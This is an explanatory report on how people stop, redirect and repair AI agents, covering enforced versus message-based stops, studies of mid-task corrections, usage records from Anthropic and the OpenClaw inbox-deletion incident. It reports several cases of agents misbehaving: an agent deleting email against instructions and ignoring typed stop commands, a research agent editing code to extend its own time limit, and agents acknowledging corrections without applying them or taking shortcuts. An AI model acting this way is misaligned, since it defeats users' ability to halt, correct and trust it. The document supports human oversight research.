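An agent can keep going even after a person notices a fault in time and gives the right command. This depends largely on whether the command goes to the model or to the program around it, which Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls the harness.

An enforced stop acts on the harness or something outside it, for example by ending the agent's process or revoking its passwords. A message stop, the kind that failed in the OpenClaw inbox incident, is text that the model has to process and act on.

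Instructions given in advance, such as "stop before you send anything", are also messages, and they can lose their effect during a long task. OpenAI reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. The company trained a model to remember them better and added a monitor that can pause the session and let the user decide whether to continue. The pause is enforced, so it works even if the model has forgotten the instruction.

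### After the user gives the command

If a user notices wrong amounts after an agent has passed a list of 300 invoices to a mailing tool, typing "stop" may not prevent the tool from sending them all. In a simple harness, the model receives new text only after the tool has finished.

Ending the agent's process is quicker, but a tool running on the mail provider's computers may still work through the rest of the list. Withdrawing the agent's password blocks its next request, but not necessarily one the provider has already accepted. To save the remaining invoices, the stop button must also cancel the job at the provider, which a designer has to plan for in advance.

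Messages can also wait while the model is thinking. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) note in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* that the interfaces of closed commercial models don't let anyone insert text into the model's reasoning. The harness must either hold the message until the model has finished or cut the model off and restart it with the message included. A held message can wait several minutes, since one open model in their tests took more than six minutes on average per programming problem.

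The wait is harmless if the harness delivers the message before it carries out the model's next action, because the model doesn't send any invoices while it is thinking. If the harness carries out the action first, the message could arrive too late to prevent the damage, even if the user typed "stop" six minutes before it happened.

An enforced stop skips the message queue, but it should also empty the queue. Otherwise, when somebody restarts the agent, it could act on an earlier message, such as "now send the reminders too".

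If the agent has shared the invoices among three helper agents, a typed stop reaches only the lead agent, which has to pass it on. Each helper may not receive it until the tool it is using has finished. An enforced stop reaches the helpers only if its designers included them, for example by giving all the agents on a task a shared identifier and checking it whenever one of them requests output from a model. *Control Room*, which OpenAI introduced in November 2026, makes this kind of check for OpenAI's research jobs. OpenAI says it cuts off a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop the job. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) reports that the job's own code keeps running and that Control Room does not undo anything the job has already done.

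Deciding to order a stop can take much longer than 35 seconds. In September 2026, a monitor at OpenAI flagged a training run within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, the run didn't stop automatically as expected, people were confused about whether it should stop, and another two and a half hours passed before somebody ended it by hand. The people involved were presumably specialists, so a lack of technical knowledge is unlikely to explain the delay.

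### Changing the task partway through

A harness can't fully enforce a redirect, because the model has to work out what to do instead. *IHBench* (2026), a test for voice agents, gives the example of an agent that is explaining an insurance claim when the customer cuts in to say that the address was for work, not home. The agent has to stop talking, recognize the remark as a correction, apply it, and resume at the right step without repeating what the customer has already heard. A harness could make the agent stop talking, but the other steps depend mostly on the model.

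Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested how well web agents cope with such changes. They started with 165 tasks on test websites that included a forum, a shop and a map. For each task, an AI model wrote three altered requests, each with a later message to put it right, and the researchers reviewed them:

- **Addition:** the request lacked a detail, which the message supplied.
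- **Revision:** the request contained a mistake, which the message corrected.
- **Retraction:** the request contained an extra condition, which the message dropped.

The researchers first let each agent work on the altered request without interruption. They then replayed the first 60% of its actions, inserted the message and let the agent continue. The run succeeded if the agent did what the user finally wanted.

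The table gives the success rates for all six models, calculated from the paper's counts. The rates in brackets are for the same agents when they never received the message.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (13%) | 54% (2%) | 52% (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (13%) | 41% (4%) | 39% (26%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% (8%) | 37% (5%) | 38% (18%) |
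| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% (12%) | 26% (2%) | 30% (16%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 27% (8%) | 26% (1%) | 28% (20%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% (8%) | 18% (2%) | 19% (13%) |

(Two captions in the appendix swap the labels for success and failure. These rates follow the definition in the main text, which matches the paper's graphs.)

No kind of change was clearly the hardest. Each model's success rates on the three kinds differ by only a few percentage points, which could easily be chance with 165 tasks. The kind of change matters more when the agent never receives the message. An agent that misses a revision almost always fails, because it is working on the wrong task, but one that misses a retraction may still succeed, because an answer that meets the retracted condition is sometimes also correct without it.

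Across the six models, retractions turned 22% of successes into failures, while additions and revisions each turned 19%. The counts differ more, at 45 for retractions, 20 for additions and 5 for revisions, largely because there were more successes to lose with retractions. Some of these losses may not be due to the message, since an agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next.

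The experiment also can't show how much harm the interruption itself does, because the comparison runs never gave the agents the correct request from the start. Opus's 55% completion rate would suggest little harm if it would have completed 60% of the tasks that way, but considerable harm if it would have completed 90%.

In one of the failures, the agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user gave a different starting point. An agent can acknowledge such a message but leave the old starting point in the form and then report times for the wrong route. As with Ding and colleagues' robot, an acknowledgment is weak evidence that the command has taken effect, so the user should check the form.

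Success rates rose quickly during the first ten or so actions after the message and then leveled off. Opus, for example, had completed about 50% of the addition tasks after ten actions and 55% after thirty. If an agent is still working long after a correction, the user has some reason to step in again, though how many actions to allow first will depend on the task.

Zou and colleagues also report that larger models did best when the message came late, while smaller ones did better when it came early. For Opus, success rose from 47% when the message came a fifth of the way through to 57% when it came four fifths of the way through. The evidence for the smaller models is weaker because the figures for Haiku and DeepSeek are identical on every website at three of the four message positions, which must be a copying error.

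Another test spread the correct request over three messages that mixed different kinds of change. Opus succeeded on 42% of tasks with all three messages, a lower rate than with any single change. Combining several corrections may be harder than applying one, but the initial requests in this test were also further from what the user wanted.

Non-experts may get worse results than these. Each message contained exactly the missing information, whereas people often give incomplete instructions, such as telling a robot to go "to the right". None of the messages told the agent to abandon the task. *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) comes closer to testing that, with 20 scenarios in which a user may withdraw a task, add one or change the priorities while a voice agent's tools are running.

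### Interrupting a model while it thinks

Wu and colleagues interrupted models partway through their reasoning, before they answered. The main experiments used three fairly small open models (Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small 1.2) on mathematics and programming problems. The researchers interrupted each model at points from 10% to 90% of the way through its usual reasoning and did one of three things.

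The researchers sometimes interrupted the model's reasoning and demanded an answer. Accuracy was generally higher the longer the model had been allowed to think. But when interrupted early on a hard problem, the models often kept reasoning inside the answer, making it up to ten times as long as usual. This is a nuisance for someone who wants a quick answer, but it matters less to someone who only wants the agent to stop, because the harness can stop requesting text.

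In other trials, models were asked to hurry. On harder problems, some then stopped reasoning almost immediately and answered wrongly, and accuracy fell by up to 30%. A user who types "just finish quickly" may therefore get a worse result than one who waits or stops the agent.

The third kind of interruption corrected the problem itself. One programming problem described a jury whose lowest score was 0, and the correction changed it to 1. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when corrections came late. The models had been told to expect corrections, but they often treated the corrections as suspect and went back to the original wording.

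The researchers reduced this doubt by adding a few sentences, written as if by the model, saying it had verified that the user sent the correction. This solved the problem on the easier mathematics tests but not on the hardest one or on programming. A harness should add such a statement only after checking who sent the message. Otherwise it could make an agent more willing to obey a stranger, as an agent did in the case Perez reports.

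It isn't clear whether newer models handle interruptions better. Within one family of models that differed in size rather than age, the versions with 8 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) responded appropriately to corrections, while the version with 1.7 billion did badly even on easy problems. Wu and colleagues couldn't properly test closed models because of limits on their interfaces. The web experiment included closed models, but its results aren't comparable because it delivered the message between actions. Its models all date from 2025, and current ones may well do better. OpenAI reports that training improved its model's memory for instructions, which supports this expectation, though it is the company's own account.

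### Repairing what an agent has done

After an agent has caused harm, a user may want it to repair the damage. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what people look for in a repair. In one example, an agent installs a software update containing malicious code. The agent could disconnect the computer from the network, remove the update and scan for viruses, restore a backup, or wipe the disk and change every password. Disconnecting is the quickest option, and wiping the disk and changing every password is the most thorough.

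The researchers asked 20 people with programming skills to compare written repair plans and explain their choices. They turned the explanations into eight criteria, such as speed, thoroughness and avoiding new harm, which 230 people then used to judge 1,130 pairs of plans. People preferred plans that were fast and dealt narrowly with the main problem, even if the repair was less thorough or lasting. Priorities varied with the situation. For example, people cared more about communication and being consulted when the agent worked in mental health support. The study didn't ask which files or accounts to restore first.

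People often disagreed about which plan was better. Two people judged each of 130 pairs, and their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.15 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). If that figure refers to the overall choice, and each option was chosen equally often, the two people agreed about 57% of the time. An agent that follows the average preference will therefore often choose a repair its own user wouldn't have chosen, which is a good reason to show the user the plan first.

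To steer an agent, Li and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write ten repair plans for each situation. A small model trained on the human judgments scored the plans, and the agent carried out the highest-scoring one. They tested this method on 50 Linux desktop tasks. In one, an agent had posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a public chat channel. The agent then deleted the message, checked who still had access, shared the file in the right channel and told the people concerned.

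Human judges preferred the steered agent's repair an estimated 67% of the time when comparing it with a repair by the same model without steering. A preferred repair could still be incomplete, so this figure doesn't measure how often repairs succeeded. The experiment also began after the harm had been detected, so it didn't test whether a user would notice the harm.

Some damage can't be undone, and repairing other damage takes resources that the agent doesn't have. Deleting the message in the example removes the spreadsheet from the channel, but colleagues who have already read it still know what it said. An agent can restore a deleted file only if a copy exists, and restoring an old version may erase work that other people have done since. It can request a refund for a mistaken payment, but the recipient may have to agree.

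An enforced stop can also prevent an agent from repairing its mistakes. If the stop takes away the agent's passwords, the agent can't delete a message it posted, but giving them back lets a system that has just made a serious mistake act again. A designer could halt the agent, show the user a repair plan, and then grant only the access the plan requires.

### Practicing a stop

Homeland Security Newswire proposes stand-down drills, in which an organization orders its agents to stop and checks that they have lost access to all systems and ceased all activity. It recommends running these drills before giving agents access to real systems. It also recommends testing agents that work together as a team, because testing them one at a time can miss what they can do together.

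The article proposes the drill but gives no results. To test non-experts with it, an organization could have the agent's ordinary user give the order while a tool is running, then count the actions the agent completes afterwards. It could also have the user find out, without help, whether the agent has halted. An engineer can check the system's records, but the user may have only the chat window.

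## Usage records and incidents

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, normally asks its user to approve each action, but users can turn these requests off and interrupt the agent only when they want to. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's own records to measure how often users turn off the requests and how often they interrupt the agent.

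As people gained experience, they required approvals less often and interrupted the agent more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. People with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.

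The two rates are hard to compare because one is a share of sessions and the other is a share of turns. A typical session has about four turns. If interruptions were independent, interrupting 5% of turns would mean at least one interruption in about 19% of sessions, and interrupting 9% would mean about 31%. Even experienced users would leave most sessions uninterrupted. The technology news site The Decoder concluded that experienced users "don't intervene much more often" than new users.

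### Why experienced users interrupt more

Anthropic's main explanation is that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. A new user can refuse an action before it happens, so they have less need to interrupt. Someone who has switched off approval requests has to catch a faulty action while the agent is working. Anthropic adds that experienced users may also have a better sense of when to step in.

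Anthropic's analysis also acknowledges that experienced users may be giving the agent harder tasks, which need more human input. People who keep using the agent may also differ from those who give up. The records cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the analysis five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have interrupted the agent often from the start.

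The invented figures below show how the same rise, from 50 interruptions per 1,000 turns to 90, could come about in three ways.

| | Turns with a fault | Faulty turns interrupted | Sound turns interrupted | Share of faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New users | 100 | 40 | 10 | 40% |
| Experienced users with better judgment | 100 | 80 | 10 | 80% |
| Experienced users with harder tasks | 200 | 80 | 10 | 40% |
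| Experienced users who are more impatient | 100 | 40 | 50 | 40% |

People supervise better only in the first of these cases. With harder tasks, they interrupt more but also miss more faults, 120 instead of 60.

Many interruptions also have little to do with faults. Anthropic had Claude, the model behind the agent, sort the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, people supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, people had received enough help to continue alone, in another 7% they wanted to do the next step themselves, and in 5% they changed what they wanted. Someone who takes over because the agent has already helped enough has neither caught a fault nor raised a false alarm.

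Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic presents this decline as a good sign, and the rise in interruptions among more experienced customers as evidence of active monitoring. Both interpretations are plausible, so neither a high nor a low interruption rate is enough to show that people supervise well.

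The agent also stopped to ask for clarification, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. When the agent asks a question, the user can redirect it without first noticing a fault. But Anthropic warns that the agent may ask at the wrong moments.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Claude classified 87% of actions on the simplest tasks as involving a person, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes counted human involvement where there was none. About 8,000 of the actions (0.8%) seemed irreversible.

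### Users from outside software

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) addresses more directly whether non-experts can direct an agent. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each session and, where it could, inferred the user's occupation.

People in software jobs achieved what they set out to do, with evidence such as passing tests, in about 30% of their sessions, compared with 26% for people in other jobs. In sessions that produced code, the figures were 34% for people in software jobs and 29% for others.

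Knowledge of the task made more difference. Claude rated this knowledge separately from occupation, so an accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert if they knew exactly which accounting rules a program had to follow and noticed when it mishandled one. The rates below adjust for the kind of work, its estimated value and several other differences.

| Outcome | Novice at the task | Intermediate or better |
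|---|---|---|
| Success with clear evidence | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, which is encouraging for people who know their work reasonably well but aren't specialists.

Some of the difference may come from how Anthropic measured expertise. Claude rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, and it judged success from the same record. A user who happened to catch an error could therefore look both more expert and more successful. The evidence of success is also limited because people often hand over code that passes its tests but is wrong, as Dissanayake and colleagues showed. People outside software who choose to use a coding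 agent are probably more comfortable with computers than most of their coworkers.

Anthropic defines an abandoned session as one that failed without producing any code. A novice who gives up on an agent that is getting nowhere may be right to stop. But people who knew more about the task rescued many sessions that had run into similar trouble, so at least some of the novices probably missed a redirect that could have helped.

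Each message from a novice also set off fewer actions, typically about five, compared with twelve for experts. This gives novices more chances to notice a fault in the same amount of the agent's work, if they can recognize it. Users overall made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, such as which files to change. A user may therefore approve the right goal without ever seeing the decision that causes the damage.

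### Four styles of supervision on the web

Usage records can show that somebody interrupted an agent, but seldom what the person was thinking. For *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) collected actions and explanations from 20 people who used an agent in their own web browsers. Each person did ten set tasks, such as searching for nutritionist jobs in Ohio, and ten of their own choice. The resulting collection of 400 tasks is called CowCorpus.

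The participants were 20 to 30 years old. The researchers describe them all as familiar with agents, though some rated their own familiarity as low as 1 or 2 out of 7. They watched an installation video and read a description of the study. The agent highlighted each action before taking it, and the user could let the agent continue, pause it or take over.

CowCorpus contains 2,748 actions by the agent and 1,476 by people, according to the main text. But the averages per task imply only about 500 human actions, so people may have taken anywhere from 16% to 35% of the actions.

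Guo and colleagues used a clustering program to sort the participants into four groups:

| Style | When people stepped in | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Seldom, and usually late | They tended to finish the task themselves |
| Hands-on | Often, and fairly late | They and the agent took turns |
| Hands-off | Hardly ever | The agent did nearly everything |
| Collaborative | Selectively, and earlier | They returned control to the agent |

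The researchers set the program to find four groups, so the groups are useful descriptions but don't prove that there are exactly four kinds of overseer. The styles can't be ranked by safety, because a hands-off user may have checked every step and found nothing wrong, or may have stopped paying attention.

Participants often stepped in because the agent had made a mistake or got stuck. In one case, it chose a location filter before it had finished searching for the product. They also stepped in when the agent's choices didn't match their preferences, which they had sometimes failed to mention. For example, people asked for toothpaste without naming a brand and realized they cared about the brand only when they saw what the agent was doing. At other times they helped the agent past a drop-down menu or a captcha. Some stopped it before anything had gone wrong, particularly if an earlier attempt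 had ended in an error.

Most tasks people chose were harmless searches for information, so few interventions were urgent. Participants could also try each task up to three times and choose which attempt to submit, so they may have left out the worst failures.

Guo and colleagues then trained models to predict when a person would step in. People had intervened at 37 of the 251 steps used for testing. A program that never predicted an intervention would be right 85.3% of the time. The best trained model was right just as often, identifying 8 of the 37 interventions and raising 8 false alarms. Interventions seem hard to predict from the screen and the earlier actions, at least with so little data.

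The researchers nevertheless built an agent that asked for help only when a model predicted that the user would intervene. Sixteen people rated it 36.8% higher on average than participants had rated the original agent. They liked having fewer interruptions, but their ratings don't measure whether the agent asked for help when it mattered. Before further training for each style, the model it was based on had also found only 8 of the 37 interventions.

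### Supervising agents at work

The 17 experienced developers whom Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed rarely watched their agents at work. Most divided a job into small pieces and checked the result of each. When they suspected trouble during a run, it was often from an indirect clue, such as the agent taking unusually long. This fits Anthropic's records, in which the median turn lasted about 45 seconds and left little to watch.

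By contrast, most of the people whom Pu and colleagues interviewed said they often watched their agents. These agents ran for longer, which may explain the difference. Both groups came mainly from large technology companies, and neither study measured how often people looked at the screen.

Two of Dhanorkar and Passi's participants said that correcting an agent partway through was inefficient and unreliable. One found that the agent didn't "get back on track", so instead of redirecting it, they would stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Starting again makes sense for code, which can be thrown away, but not for actions that can't be undone. The developers also felt they had to review everything again after each correction, because the agent might have changed something else.

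*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. The biologists and computer scientists there examine the results and records afterwards instead of watching the agents continuously. They sometimes find that an agent completed a task by taking a shortcut or using misaligned data. Even these specialists needed a closer review to find such faults. A pause button would have been little help during the run because nobody yet knew there was a reason to press it.

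Passi and Singh also describe how the company Sakana AI tested a research agent with a time limit on each experiment. When experiments took too long, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit. A limit that the agent can rewrite isn't an enforced stop, even if the user set it up correctly.

They argue more broadly that companies shouldn't treat the user as the main safety mechanism. Employers and the agent's makers have to give users time, authority and a clear view of what the agent is doing. Otherwise, users may become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they couldn't prevent.

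### The OpenClaw inbox incident

In February 2026, Summer Yue tried to stop an AI agent from deleting her email. She was director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, working on making AI systems do what people intend. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that she ran on a Mac mini desktop computer.

According to *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* (Tom's Hardware), Yue, the director, asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails in an inbox to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she said so, but it started deleting messages.

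Yue saw this on her phone and typed several commands. PC Gamer (2026) reports that her screenshots begin with "do not do that", followed by variations on "stop". The agent carried on. She wrote in a post that she then ran to the Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb". She ended the agent's processes there.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records Yue's statement that the agent had lost her instruction during "context compaction". A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation gets too long, the program condenses the older parts, and details can disappear. Yue had tested the agent for weeks on what she called a toy inbox, which was presumably too small to trigger compaction. She said its success there had made her overconfident, and agreed that she had made a "rookie mistake".

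OpenClaw had a stop command that didn't depend on the model. Other users told Yue that a message containing only "stop" would have halted the agent, but PC Gamer found no such message in her screenshots. Her longer commands apparently went to the model as ordinary text, so they would work only if the model followed them.

Yue noticed the fault and decided to act in time to save at least some of her email, but her attempt failed because she didn't give the exact signal that the program recognized. Any person would have understood her, so this was mainly a design fault. Although the program could hold a conversation, it had the vocabulary problem that Furnas and colleagues described in 1987.

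She evidently didn't know the right word despite her professional knowledge, but that knowledge may have helped her find which processes to end. Unplugging the computer would also have worked, and a less technical user could have done that. Neither method is available to someone whose agent runs on a company's servers.

The developers soon made the command easier to guess. The release notes for version 2026.2.24 (OpenClaw, 2026) list new stop phrases, including "stop openclaw", "please stop", words in several other languages, and "do not do that". The last phrase suggests that Yue's case prompted the change. A stop phrase still has to be the whole message, so "don't stop until you finish" doesn't halt the agent, but "stop deleting my email" would presumably still go to the model.

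According to OpenClaw's later documentation, messages sent during a run normally reach the model at its next "model boundary", so they don't interrupt what the agent is already doing. Users can choose a setting that makes a new message abort the run, but a non-expert would have to know about it before an emergency.

The extent of the damage is unconfirmed. Dataconomy reports over 200 deleted emails, and an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says hundreds. The AI Incident Database says only that the agent reportedly attempted to delete emails. All these accounts are based on Yue's own posts, and PC Gamer raises the possibility that the incident never happened.

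### What incident reports leave out

Yue's case became news largely because of her job. If a bookkeeper lost 200 emails the same way, probably no one outside the office would hear about it. Despite the news coverage of Yue's case, the AI Incident Database created its entry almost four months after the event.

Successful stops are even less likely to appear in incident reports. Anthropic could sample 500,000 interruptions from a single product, and hardly any of them would have led to a report. Likewise, nobody reports an escalator that a passer-by stopped in time, so the death near Boston can't show how often bystanders fail to press the stop button.

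A count of failures can't give a failure rate without the number of attempts. Ten failed stops would be 1% of 1,000 attempts but 0.01% of 100,000. A rise in reports could mean that people are getting worse at stopping agents, that more people are using them, or that journalists have become more interested. Several reports may also describe the same event, as they do here.

Incident reports are better evidence of how a stop can fail than of how often stops fail. One credible case is enough to show that a program may ignore a clear command because the user added a word, and the developers could fix that fault without knowing how common it was.

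To estimate how well people supervise agents, a company would need to combine its usage records with a review of the agents' work. It could take a random sample of turns, including uninterrupted ones, and have people who know the task look for faults without telling them where the user stepped in. Comparing their judgments with the interruptions would give the numbers of hits, misses and false alarms.
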